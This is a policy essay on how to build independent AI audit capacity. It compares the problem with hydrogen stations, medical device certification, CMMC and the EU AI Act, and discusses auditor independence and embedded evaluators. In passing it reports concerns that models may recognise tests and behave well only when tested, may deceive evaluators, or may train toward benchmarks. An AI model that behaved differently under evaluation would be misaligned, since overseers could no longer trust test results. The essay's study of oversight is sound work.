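California seems to have followed the plan's geography fairly closely at first. In 2011 the California Fuel Cell Partnership chose likely cities using household incomes, hybrid car registrations and carmakers' lists of interested customers, according to its *Cluster Cities*. Its 2012 road map called for 68 stations, most of them in five clusters in the Bay Area and Southern California.

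The state was less careful about when to expand. Its clean-fuel credit program already had a reasonable condition: owners could get credits for enlarging a station only if they were selling at least half of its approved capacity. If the state had applied that test to the whole network before each round of grants, it would probably not have funded the 2019 round, because average utilisation since late 2015 has been about 18 percent.

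A condition based on demand can also be met when adding capacity won't increase sales. San Diego's only station in early 2023 was busy enough to pass almost any test of demand, but sales didn't rise after a much larger second station opened. A portable refueler might have shown this for much less money.

California also neglected the plan's provision for breakdowns. Sacramento ended up with one station and San Francisco with none. In the model, the permanent stations made their own hydrogen from natural gas, so the trailer shutdown of 2026 wouldn't have cut off their supply. Following the plan more closely would have made the network more reliable but wouldn't have removed the competition from battery cars.

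### Medical devices: a deadline without enough certifiers

A hydrogen station can open before anyone has to use it, but some laws require companies to get a certificate before enough organisations can issue one.

The European Union adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices need approval from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a national government has designated to certify products. The regulation made designation harder, so existing certifiers had to qualify again. Only 18 had done so by 2020, the year the regulation was due to apply. According to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) from Team-NB, the certifiers' trade association, the number rose to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022, 42 in 2023 and 50 in 2024.

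The EU first postponed the regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. Devices with certificates under the old rules could stay on the market until May 2024 at the latest. In March 2023, with thousands of devices still waiting, legislators extended that deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. To get the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign a contract with a certifier by that September. This condition was sensible because it gave more time to companies in the queue without rewarding those that had done nothing.

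The queue is still long. By February 2025 manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications and certifiers had issued 12,177 certificates, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR* reports that Team-NB's members, who are most of the certifiers, had received 25,978 applications and issued about 17,000 certificates by the end of 2025. The number of certificates doubled in 2024 but grew by only 45 percent in 2025, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, also cites a study for the European Commission in which more than half of device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules.

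By early 2026 there were 53 certifiers for medical devices and diagnostic tests, according to Austria's public health institute (GÖG, 2026). Manufacturers have less choice than this number suggests. Of the 41 certifiers in Team-NB's survey, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each and 33 had issued fewer than 300. A certifier may also lack approval for the type of device a company makes, which was the reason for 26 percent of refusals, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*.

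More certifiers would solve only part of the problem. Incomplete applications caused another 39 percent of refusals, and the manufacturer was responsible for 58 percent of the time certification took. For a certificate covering both a company's quality system and its product, 60 percent of certifiers needed 13 to 18 months after signing the contract, and 29 percent needed 19 to 24. If an AI audit took 18 months, the developer would usually have replaced the audited models before it was finished.

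### Defense contractors: assessors without enough customers

The US defense department began its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program in 2020, after its inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently following existing security rules. The program would require contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defense information to get an outside assessment against 110 security requirements every three years. After complaints about cost and complexity, the department simplified the program in 2021 and finalized its main rule in October 2024.

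The department did a lot to prepare the assessors. A private accreditation body authorised the firms, and a companion organisation trained and certified the individuals. By December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead a team, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the watchdog agency that serves Congress. Another 28 firms were in the queue. ExecutiveGov reported that 103 firms were authorised by May 2026.

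Assessor quality was harder to establish. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) made ten recommendations for improving the authorisation process and warned that unqualified assessors could let insecure contractors win contracts.

The contract requirements followed a three-year schedule. Self-assessments began on November 10, 2025, and outside assessments were due to begin a year later. GAO found in March 2026 that the department had no plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and could undermine the program if they became common.

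On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended the outside assessments, four months before they were due to begin. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026) also cites a shortage of assessors.

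The evidence for a shortage of assessors is mixed. ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026, 8 percent of their capacity of 1,496. But KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* reports that one assessment firm is booking well into 2027, and projects that demand will peak at about 16,000 certifications a year. ISI's figure implies capacity for nearly 18,000 a year, enough to meet that peak.

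Both companies have a commercial interest, since ISI helps contractors prepare and KLC performs assessments. ISI's capacity figure also looks high, because it implies more than two certifications a month for each of the 633 assessors, and every assessment needs at least two assessors. But even if the true capacity was half as large, assessors were using only about 17 percent of it. Most likely, few contractors were ready and most were waiting for the deadline. That would have produced a rush later, so the forecast of a shortage was credible even though assessors were idle at the time.

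Contractors' replies to the department suggest that much of the cost wasn't for assessments. According to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of news reports by the security company Hive Systems, contractors often mentioned software, specialised systems, paperwork and confusion about which information they had to protect. Many of those costs come from security rules that already applied, so suspending the outside assessments doesn't remove them.

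At a cybersecurity conference in September, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses supported the pause, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). She also criticised "point-in-time assessments" because a contractor's security can change soon after the assessor leaves. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October. They include clearer guidance for assessors and possibly a narrower restart of outside assessments, but Hive Systems notes that the department had approved none of them.

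Assessment firms that hired early for November 2026 now have to survive on voluntary customers. The next time the department announces a date, they will have good reason to put off hiring until it is closer, which would make a real shortage of assessors more likely.

### The EU AI Act: a duty without standards

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. Most of these systems' developers can check their own compliance, so they needed technical standards more than certifiers, and no backlog of applications for certification built up. A developer that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

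In November 2025 the Commission proposed a real condition for starting the high-risk duties. They would start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2, 2027, for most systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and national governments preferred certainty, so they dropped the condition and postponed the duties to those two dates.

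Fixed dates make planning easier, and companies can't delay them by slowing down work on standards. But a fixed date doesn't ensure that the standards will be finished, so legislators may face the same choice again in late 2027. The Commission's combination of a condition and a final date seems better suited to AI audits, where the methods are even less settled.

### Counting back from January 2028

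Illinois has set an unconditional start date for its annual audits. Governor Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, giving auditors and developers almost 18 months to prepare. By early December, nearly 13 months remained.

The table works backwards from January 1, 2028. All the durations are assumptions, chosen to be short but possible. The third column shows when each step would have to begin if the one above it had to finish first. The last column allows some steps to overlap.

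| Step | Assumed duration | Start, one step at a time | Start, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a working audit standard | 4 months | March 2026 | January 2027 |
| Hire and train auditors | 7 months | July 2026 | January 2027 |
| Check auditors' competence and independence | 3 months | February 2027 | May 2027 |
| Negotiate contracts and secure access | 3 months | May 2027 | May 2027 |
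| Run a trial audit | 3 months | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| Fix the problems it finds | 2 months | November 2027 | November 2027 |

The steps take 22 months if done one at a time, so the first would have had to begin four months before the governor signed the law. If the steps overlap, they take 12 months, which leaves less than a month to spare.

Agreeing on a standard in four months is probably the least realistic assumption. CMMC's training organisations told GAO that they could need up to a year just to update their courses and exams after a rule change. If the audit standard also took a year and the later steps waited for it, the preparations would finish in September 2028, eight months late.

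The first-year standard can therefore be modest. Auditors and developers could agree on what evidence supports each finding, how to choose samples, and how to report what the auditor couldn't examine. They don't have to agree on how safe a model should be, because the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer has kept its own promises.

Formal accreditation is unlikely to arrive in time, since California's criteria for auditors aren't due until the day the Illinois duty begins. In the meantime, developers could ask each candidate auditor for the names of the people who would do the work, a list of their past engagements and a declaration of financial interests. This check would be much weaker than CMMC's process, where each firm must pass a government assessment of its own security, but it would take weeks instead of years.

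The White House accord could save some time on contracts. If the six companies write the Illinois requirements into the contracts they sign this December, they would not need the negotiations planned for May, and the first engagement could double as the trial audit. A company that signs a vague contract just to meet the December deadline would have to negotiate again.

The first audits may also have little to examine. According to Levi and colleagues, the duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts on January 1, 2028, the same day as the audit duty. An auditor who began that day could read the framework but couldn't test whether the company had followed it over time. Most large developers already publish similar documents for California and New York, so a trial audit in 2027 could use them. The first Illinois audit would be more informative if it took place in the second half of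 2028.

Spreading the audits out would also reduce the number of auditors needed. If six developers each need a three-month audit in the same quarter, they need six teams. Two teams could do the same work if the audits were spread evenly over the year. Illinois could publish a voluntary audit calendar after January 1, 2027, when large developers have to start registering with the state and officials will know how many there are.

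Unlike the medical device rules, the Illinois law doesn't keep a product off the market until somebody certifies it. A shortage of auditors is therefore more likely to produce shallow audits than delayed models. Legislators might not notice, because every developer would still have a signed report. They could find out by checking how many hours of specialist work went into each audit and which of the developer's claims the auditor tested.

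### Conditions for deeper audits

A deeper duty could require auditors to rerun some of the company's tests, and later to design their own with access to every model. Each step needs more specialists, so a legislature could make it conditional on evidence that they exist, most obviously a minimum number of qualified audit teams. The count should include only teams that have finished a full audit in the past year, because medical device certification shows that an organisation can hold a designation and do very little. Each kind of risk should also have its own count. If five teams understand server security but none can test for biological weapons knowledge, the field is not ready for a duty covering both.

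Two teams could audit six developers a year if each audit took three months and the audits were spread out. A third team would let developers change auditors and give regulators a second opinion when one team has a conflict of interest. But in the earlier example, three teams would cost $30 million a year, and six clients would pay only $15 million. A condition requiring three teams would therefore not be met without another $15 million a year from retainers or a levy on developers.

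A capacity condition can recreate the chicken-and-egg problem. If the law requires deeper audits only once there are three teams, and each firm waits for deeper audits before building a team, no teams form and the deeper audits don't begin. The smaller duty has to pay for some of the people the larger one will need, or somebody has to subsidise them. It also helps to put the condition in the law in advance, so that meeting it starts the larger duty automatically. A firm can plan around that more easily than around a legislator's intention to revisit the question.

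Another condition could be that auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. To test this, two teams could use the same documents and test results to judge whether a company had met each of 40 requirements. The percentage of matching answers is a misleading score. If each team finds four failures and their answers match on 36 of the 40 requirements, they agree 90 percent of the time but have only two failures in common.

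Cohen's kappa, a standard statistical measure, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance. Two teams that each pass 90 percent of requirements at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent of the time. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most it could have improved on chance:

(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If a legislature wanted a kappa of at least 0.7, the teams would need to agree on 38 of the 40 requirements, which gives 0.72. Each team would have found four failures, and three of them would be the same.

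Two auditors can also agree and both be wrong. To test for this, an organiser could build a realistic file for an imaginary company, hide 20 faults in it, and count how many each team finds. Sixteen might be a reasonable passing score, but with so few faults, a team that finds only 60 percent on average would still pass about one time in twenty, so the test should be repeated with new files. Independent bodies would have to run these exercises and publish the results, which fits the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for public assessments of the quality and quantity of audits.

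If the median developer waits more than three months for a qualified team, a wider duty will mostly lengthen the queue. Officials should also check how busy the auditors are, because long waits suggest a shortage only when auditors are busy. If auditors are mostly idle, as CMMC's were, the clients probably aren't ready, and training more auditors won't help.

The table puts these conditions together. The thresholds are illustrative, and the first Illinois audits would provide better evidence for setting them.

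| Duty | Condition for starting it |
|---|---|
| Yearly audit of records and internal controls | None; begins January 2028 |
| Auditors also rerun a sample of the company's tests | Three teams have each finished a full audit in the past year, with a kappa of at least 0.7 on shared evidence and a median wait below three months |
| Auditors design their own tests and can examine every model | At least two teams for each kind of risk, each finding 16 of 20 hidden faults in repeated exercises, and two successful pilots at AAL-3 |

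Scarce specialists could cover more if they didn't have to examine everything every year. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews of governance and other things that change slowly, automated monitoring of things that change quickly, and extra reviews after events such as a major release or serious incident. A law could start with the yearly review and add the extra reviews once there are enough specialists to respond at short notice.

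Developers could partly control whether these conditions were met. A company that disliked deeper audits could refuse to join a pilot or take months to negotiate access, and then point out that auditors weren't ready. The law should therefore set a final date for each stage, as the Commission proposed for the AI Act, and require large developers to join pilots. If too few auditors are ready by that date, legislators can apply the new duty first to the two or three largest developers and add the others later, so that the auditors who did prepare still have clients.

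## Does the comparison hold? The argument premise by premise

The case for paying for AI audit capacity before anyone has to buy audits has the same structure as the case for building hydrogen stations early. It rests on five premises:

1. Each side of the market is waiting for the other.
2. Capacity takes longer to build than demand takes to appear.
3. Capacity that someone builds early keeps its value until demand arrives.
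4. More capacity brings more demand.
5. Early support can later end.

If all five premises are true, somebody should pay for capacity now and will only have to do so temporarily. But even if each premise independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33 percent (0.8⁵).

The case for supporting audits doesn't require all five premises. A mandate can create demand even if more auditors wouldn't, and a government can reasonably support something forever if the public benefits enough. The case for hydrogen stations for private cars depended more on the premises, because carmakers could satisfy California's sales rules with battery cars.

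### Who is waiting for whom

California's hydrogen stations and drivers needed each other, but that doesn't mean each was waiting for the other, because someone who has bought a battery car isn't waiting for a hydrogen station. Supporters can reply that nobody knows how many drivers a dense, reliable network would have won over, because California never had one. Los Angeles probably came closest, and its fleet shrank even though its stations had ample spare capacity.

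For audits, the best objection is that some large companies have stopped waiting. In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $400 million a year between them, enough for forty of the $10 million specialist teams in the earlier examples. The companies may invest less than they expect, and some of the money may go to tools or to Anthropic's own staff, but it is still hard to describe a field that attracts this much money as stuck.

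The reply is that these two companies can absorb the loss if they are wrong, while a new specialist firm with no rich sponsor still has good reason to wait. The premise therefore seems to hold for independent specialists but not for the field as a whole. If so, the capacity growing fastest is the kind with the closest ties to developers.

### Which side is slower

The second premise holds less clearly for hydrogen than station opening times suggest. The stations in California's first round took a median of about four years to open, while a driver can buy a car in an afternoon. But a station needs hundreds of drivers, and they arrived much more slowly than planners expected, so California ended up with more station capacity than demand.

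A legislature can create demand for audits suddenly, with a single vote. Illinois gave auditors about 18 months, and the White House accord gave six companies less than a month to hire an auditor. Training an expert takes years, so the premise is much stronger for audits than for stations.

A skeptic could answer that a good assessment needs little labor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team at Anthropic in autumn 2026 was equal to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or a little over half a person-year. Doing the same at six developers would take about three and a half person-years, which METR's present staff could supply.

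But that work mostly answered one question, and imprecisely. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier pace, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The team also relied on methods that METR had spent years developing, so a government can't produce such a team just by paying for eleven weeks of work.

### What survives until the customers come

A station can be almost worthless once its customers leave, because equipment such as a hydrogen compressor has few other uses.

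Trained auditors can move to other work, but this protects their income more than the public's investment. If a donor pays to train ten auditors and developers hire eight of them, the training may still make AI somewhat safer, but only two of the ten remain independent.

Test methods lose value much faster. METR (2025) reported that the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them. Suppose the longest task in a new set is sixteen times as long as the best models can manage. If the length they can manage keeps doubling every four months, the pace METR has measured, models would catch up in sixteen months. Making the task twice as long would add only four months.

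A test may also stop working without anyone noticing, because models can learn to recognise it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception may behave well whenever it detects a test, and expects more capable models to be better at hiding that awareness.

So it makes sense to hire people early and write most of the tests late. An audit organisation's working rules, such as how it handles secrets and conflicts of interest, should also last. Fathom, a group that wants more independent checking of AI, makes a similar distinction in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* It argues that the standards bodies, accreditation and independence rules of older audit professions transfer well to AI, but their technical methods mostly don't.

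### Whether auditors bring more audits

The first public chargers in a Norwegian county helped sell electric cars, so capacity can create demand, though San Diego's second hydrogen station apparently didn't help sell hydrogen cars. The mechanism was at least simple in both places, because a driver who sees a new station has one more reason to buy the car.

More auditors could increase demand for audits by making lawmakers more willing to require them. Competition between developers might also increase demand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He reports that once a few recruits do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Such competition could spread audits without a law, though Amodei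 is not a neutral judge of this theory because he founded Anthropic partly on it.

Voluntary audits might instead reduce the demand for compulsory ones. A developer that has invited evaluators in can argue that a law is unnecessary, and lawmakers may be inclined to agree. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic, which proposes to go first, is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The evidence so far is slightly against this worry, since Illinois passed its audit law by large majorities after METR had begun publishing voluntary reviews, but that is only one state.

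The feedback is weaker for audits than it was for cars because there are so few clients. A good charging network can attract thousands of new drivers, each of whom makes the next charger more profitable. Doubling the number of auditors can only lead existing frontier developers to buy deeper or more frequent audits, since it doesn't create new developers.

### Whether the support can end

California is still paying for hydrogen stations 22 years after it began planning them. Supporters can argue that the stations have needed support for longer because that support was unsteady, but they now bear the burden of proof.

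Support for audits could end sooner, because a mandate makes developers pay for them. The public benefit of audits doesn't have to attract voluntary customers, just as catalytic converters didn't depend on drivers choosing to buy them.

However, once donors and governments stop paying, the money has to come from the companies that the auditors examine. Having developers pay auditors directly would be easiest, but it would also threaten the auditors' independence most. A levy could keep the money out of the developers' control, though somebody would have to run it permanently. So even if the subsidy is temporary, an institution between the developer and the auditor will probably still be needed after it ends.

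### A driver wants fuel, but a developer may not want an audit

Competition affects audits differently from hydrogen stations because a driver wants a full tank, while a developer may want a lenient audit or none. A second station nearby gives drivers a better price or a shorter queue, but a second auditor gives the developer another chance of finding one who will approve its work.

Suppose a developer's safety measures are borderline, and each auditor has a 30 percent chance of accepting them. If an official assigns the auditor, the developer passes 30 percent of the time. If the developer can privately consult two auditors and hire one that would accept, it passes 51 percent of the time (1 − 0.7²). With five auditors, that rises to 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). Real auditors would agree with each other more often than this calculation assumes, and a developer can't always predict their verdicts,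 so the true effect should be smaller. Still, unless someone restricts how developers choose, adding auditors makes it easier to find a lenient one.

Good auditors won't necessarily displace bad ones, either, because outsiders struggle to tell them apart. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", even after seeing auditors' impressive résumés. Drivers can spot a failed hydrogen station much more easily, because the pump doesn't work.

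A poor audit can do damage because it looks like a good one. Suppose one developer in ten has a serious hidden fault. A careful audit finds the fault 80 percent of the time, a shallow audit finds it 20 percent of the time, and neither raises false alarms. A clean report from the careful audit lowers the chance of a hidden fault from 10 percent to about 2 percent, while a clean report from the shallow one lowers it only to about 8 percent. A regulator who mistakes the shallow audit for a careful one will therefore think the risk is about a quarter of what it is. An idle hydrogen station wastes money, but it doesn't mislead drivers about how much fuel they have.

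### Who pays the auditor

In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's AI safety law, Josephine Schwab argues that a developer has leverage over an auditor's findings if it pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. Schwab's example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while also selling it consulting services. If Andersen displeased Enron, it could lose both its audit fees and its consulting fees.

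Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried a different system on a random group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, with a later bonus for accuracy, and other teams rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

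The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The rechecks also worked because a second team could measure the same chimney, and there is not yet a comparable way to recheck whether a model would try to escape human control. A similar system for AI could check whether an auditor ran the agreed tests and reported them honestly, but it would have trouble rewarding correct judgments about the most serious risks.

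Anthropic's partnership with Accenture shows why the share of fees that one client pays isn't enough to judge an auditor's independence. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year. Even if Anthropic's entire $200 million a year went to Accenture as fees, that would be only about 0.3 percent of its revenue, far below the 10 or 15 percent that worries people in other fields. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A firm that relies on Anthropic's products and helps other companies adopt AI has reasons beyond its audit fees to prefer good news.

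Anthropic itself says that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither is available yet. It has also proposed stricter rules for the whole industry. According to The Decoder, each large developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep developers from shopping for lenient ones. Accenture might struggle to qualify if being a major customer counts as a financial tie.

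METR's critics argue that refusing fees isn't enough to make it independent of AI developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR accepts free use of developers' models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which got the money from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

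None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding, and the $10 million is small beside the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months of 2026. The field is so small that most experts have some such connection. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" today. Waiting for auditors with no ties would leave almost no auditors, so the practical question is which ties to ban and which to disclose.

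Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and would standardise the terms on which companies hire auditors, so a company couldn't offer better terms to a friendlier firm. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Those would be a real burden in such a small field. If three or four people at a 35-person organisation had to wait a year before working on the developer they knew best, the organisation would go without some of its most useful people for that work.

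### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". As Gyges quotes the proposal, the evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic would do this immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Nolan (2026) covered the announcement for Fortune in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. METR's embedded team started work in October.

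Amodei's reason is that publishing more doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but he concedes in the September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator working in the office can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release, and ask an engineer what a document leaves out.

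METR's assessment that autumn shows what such access can reveal. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been accurate, but only someone who had read both versions could see how close the estimate was to two.

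Critics of embedding worry first that auditors will become friends with the staff they audit. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who have a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before the embedding began, because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees.

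METR's published record is the best evidence that friendly evaluators can still criticise their hosts. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. In November, after eleven weeks of close contact, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic again, this time about whether its models might have crossed a warning threshold. But in both cases METR was disputing the company's reasoning. It hasn't yet had to publish a finding that would force Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model, which would be a much harder test.

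The right to redact is another weakness. Amodei says Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavorable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any such right has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects commercial and political motives to determine what is redacted. In METR's four-company assessment from early 2026, the redactions mostly didn't affect the conclusions, but in the November assessment they removed most of the best evidence, though METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the evidence could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the same reason applies to much of the evidence an outsider would need to judge how fast Anthropic is moving.

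Gyges's most persuasive objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Can the company end the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Anthropic | Yes |
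| Illinois auditor from 2028 | Usually the developer | The developer | It can change auditors but must have one |
| US bank supervisor | A government agency, often from fees on banks | The agency | No |

The last row suggests that who pays for oversight matters less than who chooses the overseer and who can dismiss them. Banks fund much of their own supervision but cannot replace a strict supervisor. Amodei's November essay lists embedded evaluators among five principles for future AI legislation, and a law could also take away developers' power to replace a strict evaluator. Until then, an evaluator who expects to be useful inside a company for years has a reason to avoid a fight that could end their access, even if nobody threatens to end it.

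Rotating evaluators between companies would limit their friendships with staff, but it would use up scarce time. If each evaluator needs three months to learn a company's tools and records, moving every year takes a quarter of their time, and moving every two years takes an eighth. Two years seems a reasonable compromise while there are so few evaluators. Having an outsider with no friends at the company review each report would take less time.

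Some critics have nearly the opposite worry. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes evaluators as a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts who want power over a technology, and compares them to the people who fought disinformation on social media. It cites the political views of METR's chief executive and METR's work with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. An evaluator's opinions about immigration are little evidence of whether a test was sound. But an evaluator that one political party distrusts will have trouble settling a dispute about a dangerous model, so the field has practical reasons to recruit widely and publish its methods.

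### Build now, or wait for better methods

People who want audit capacity now mostly argue from the speed of AI progress. Amodei was alarmed by AI's growing role in building its successors and by the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR's estimate gives an idea of how far models could advance while audits wait. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice their earlier pace, they would advance as much during an 18-month delay to perfect audit methods as they previously did in three years. The equivalent would be about two years at the low end of METR's range and four and a half at the high end.

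Fathom also argues from history. The US required proper company accounts only after the crash of 1929, and created its oversight board for auditors only after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. With AI, the profession could be built before a disaster. Brown wants people to be "ready to go when the dominoes start falling". But those disasters also taught lawmakers which failures to guard against. If the profession forms first, auditors have to guess which failures matter, and could end up checking the wrong things.

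Cotra fears something similar. Cotra thinks outside evaluators have valuable work to do, but that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Developers report good scores on tests of their models' behavior, and outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to pass. If an auditing standard adopted those tests today, developers would have an even stronger reason to train for them.

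The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that early rules can also protect companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change what employers did. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, so an employer can decide that its tool isn't covered. A frontier developer could similarly pass an audit of a weak safety plan and use the result to win customers or defend itself in court.

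Schwab's partial answer is an audit law covering four kinds of work: checking whether the developer follows its own plan, repeating its tests of what a model can do, attacking its safeguards, and judging whether the plan is good enough. The last has no accepted standard, but Schwab wants the law to require it and let regulators write the criteria afterwards, because otherwise the lack of a standard becomes a permanent excuse for not developing one. The delays to Europe's AI Act show the danger of this approach, since a law can impose a duty before the standards for meeting it exist. Schwab would also let developers choose their own auditors during a transition of about 18 months, while a public body sets up accreditation.

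Separating the rules about auditors from the rules about models would resolve much of the dispute. Rules on conflicts of interest, access and what a report must disclose don't depend on the latest model, so there is little reason to delay them. The AEF-1 standard already includes some of these rules, and the STREAM standard sets out what developers should publish about their tests for chemical and biological dangers. Setting a fixed score at which a model counts as "safe" is much riskier, because developers can train toward the score and the next model may make it meaningless.

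Fathom suggests treating technical standards as a minimum that auditors can exceed. But if the developer pays for every extra day of auditing and the minimum already satisfies the law, few auditors will exceed it. The minimum therefore needs an expiry date. Anthropic has proposed reviewing, at least once a year, the criteria that determine which developers its rules would cover. The tests themselves probably need replacing at least that often.

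Cotra would prefer companies to publish more of the evidence, so that many researchers can argue about it and work out what a good standard would be. That would improve methods faster than leaving the evidence with a few auditors who can't discuss it. Publication can't replace audits completely, because some evidence could help a competitor or an attacker. An audit law could still require auditors to publish their methods, including the tests that failed or that a model learned to recognise. Those failures would reveal few company secrets and would be most useful to the people writing the next standard.
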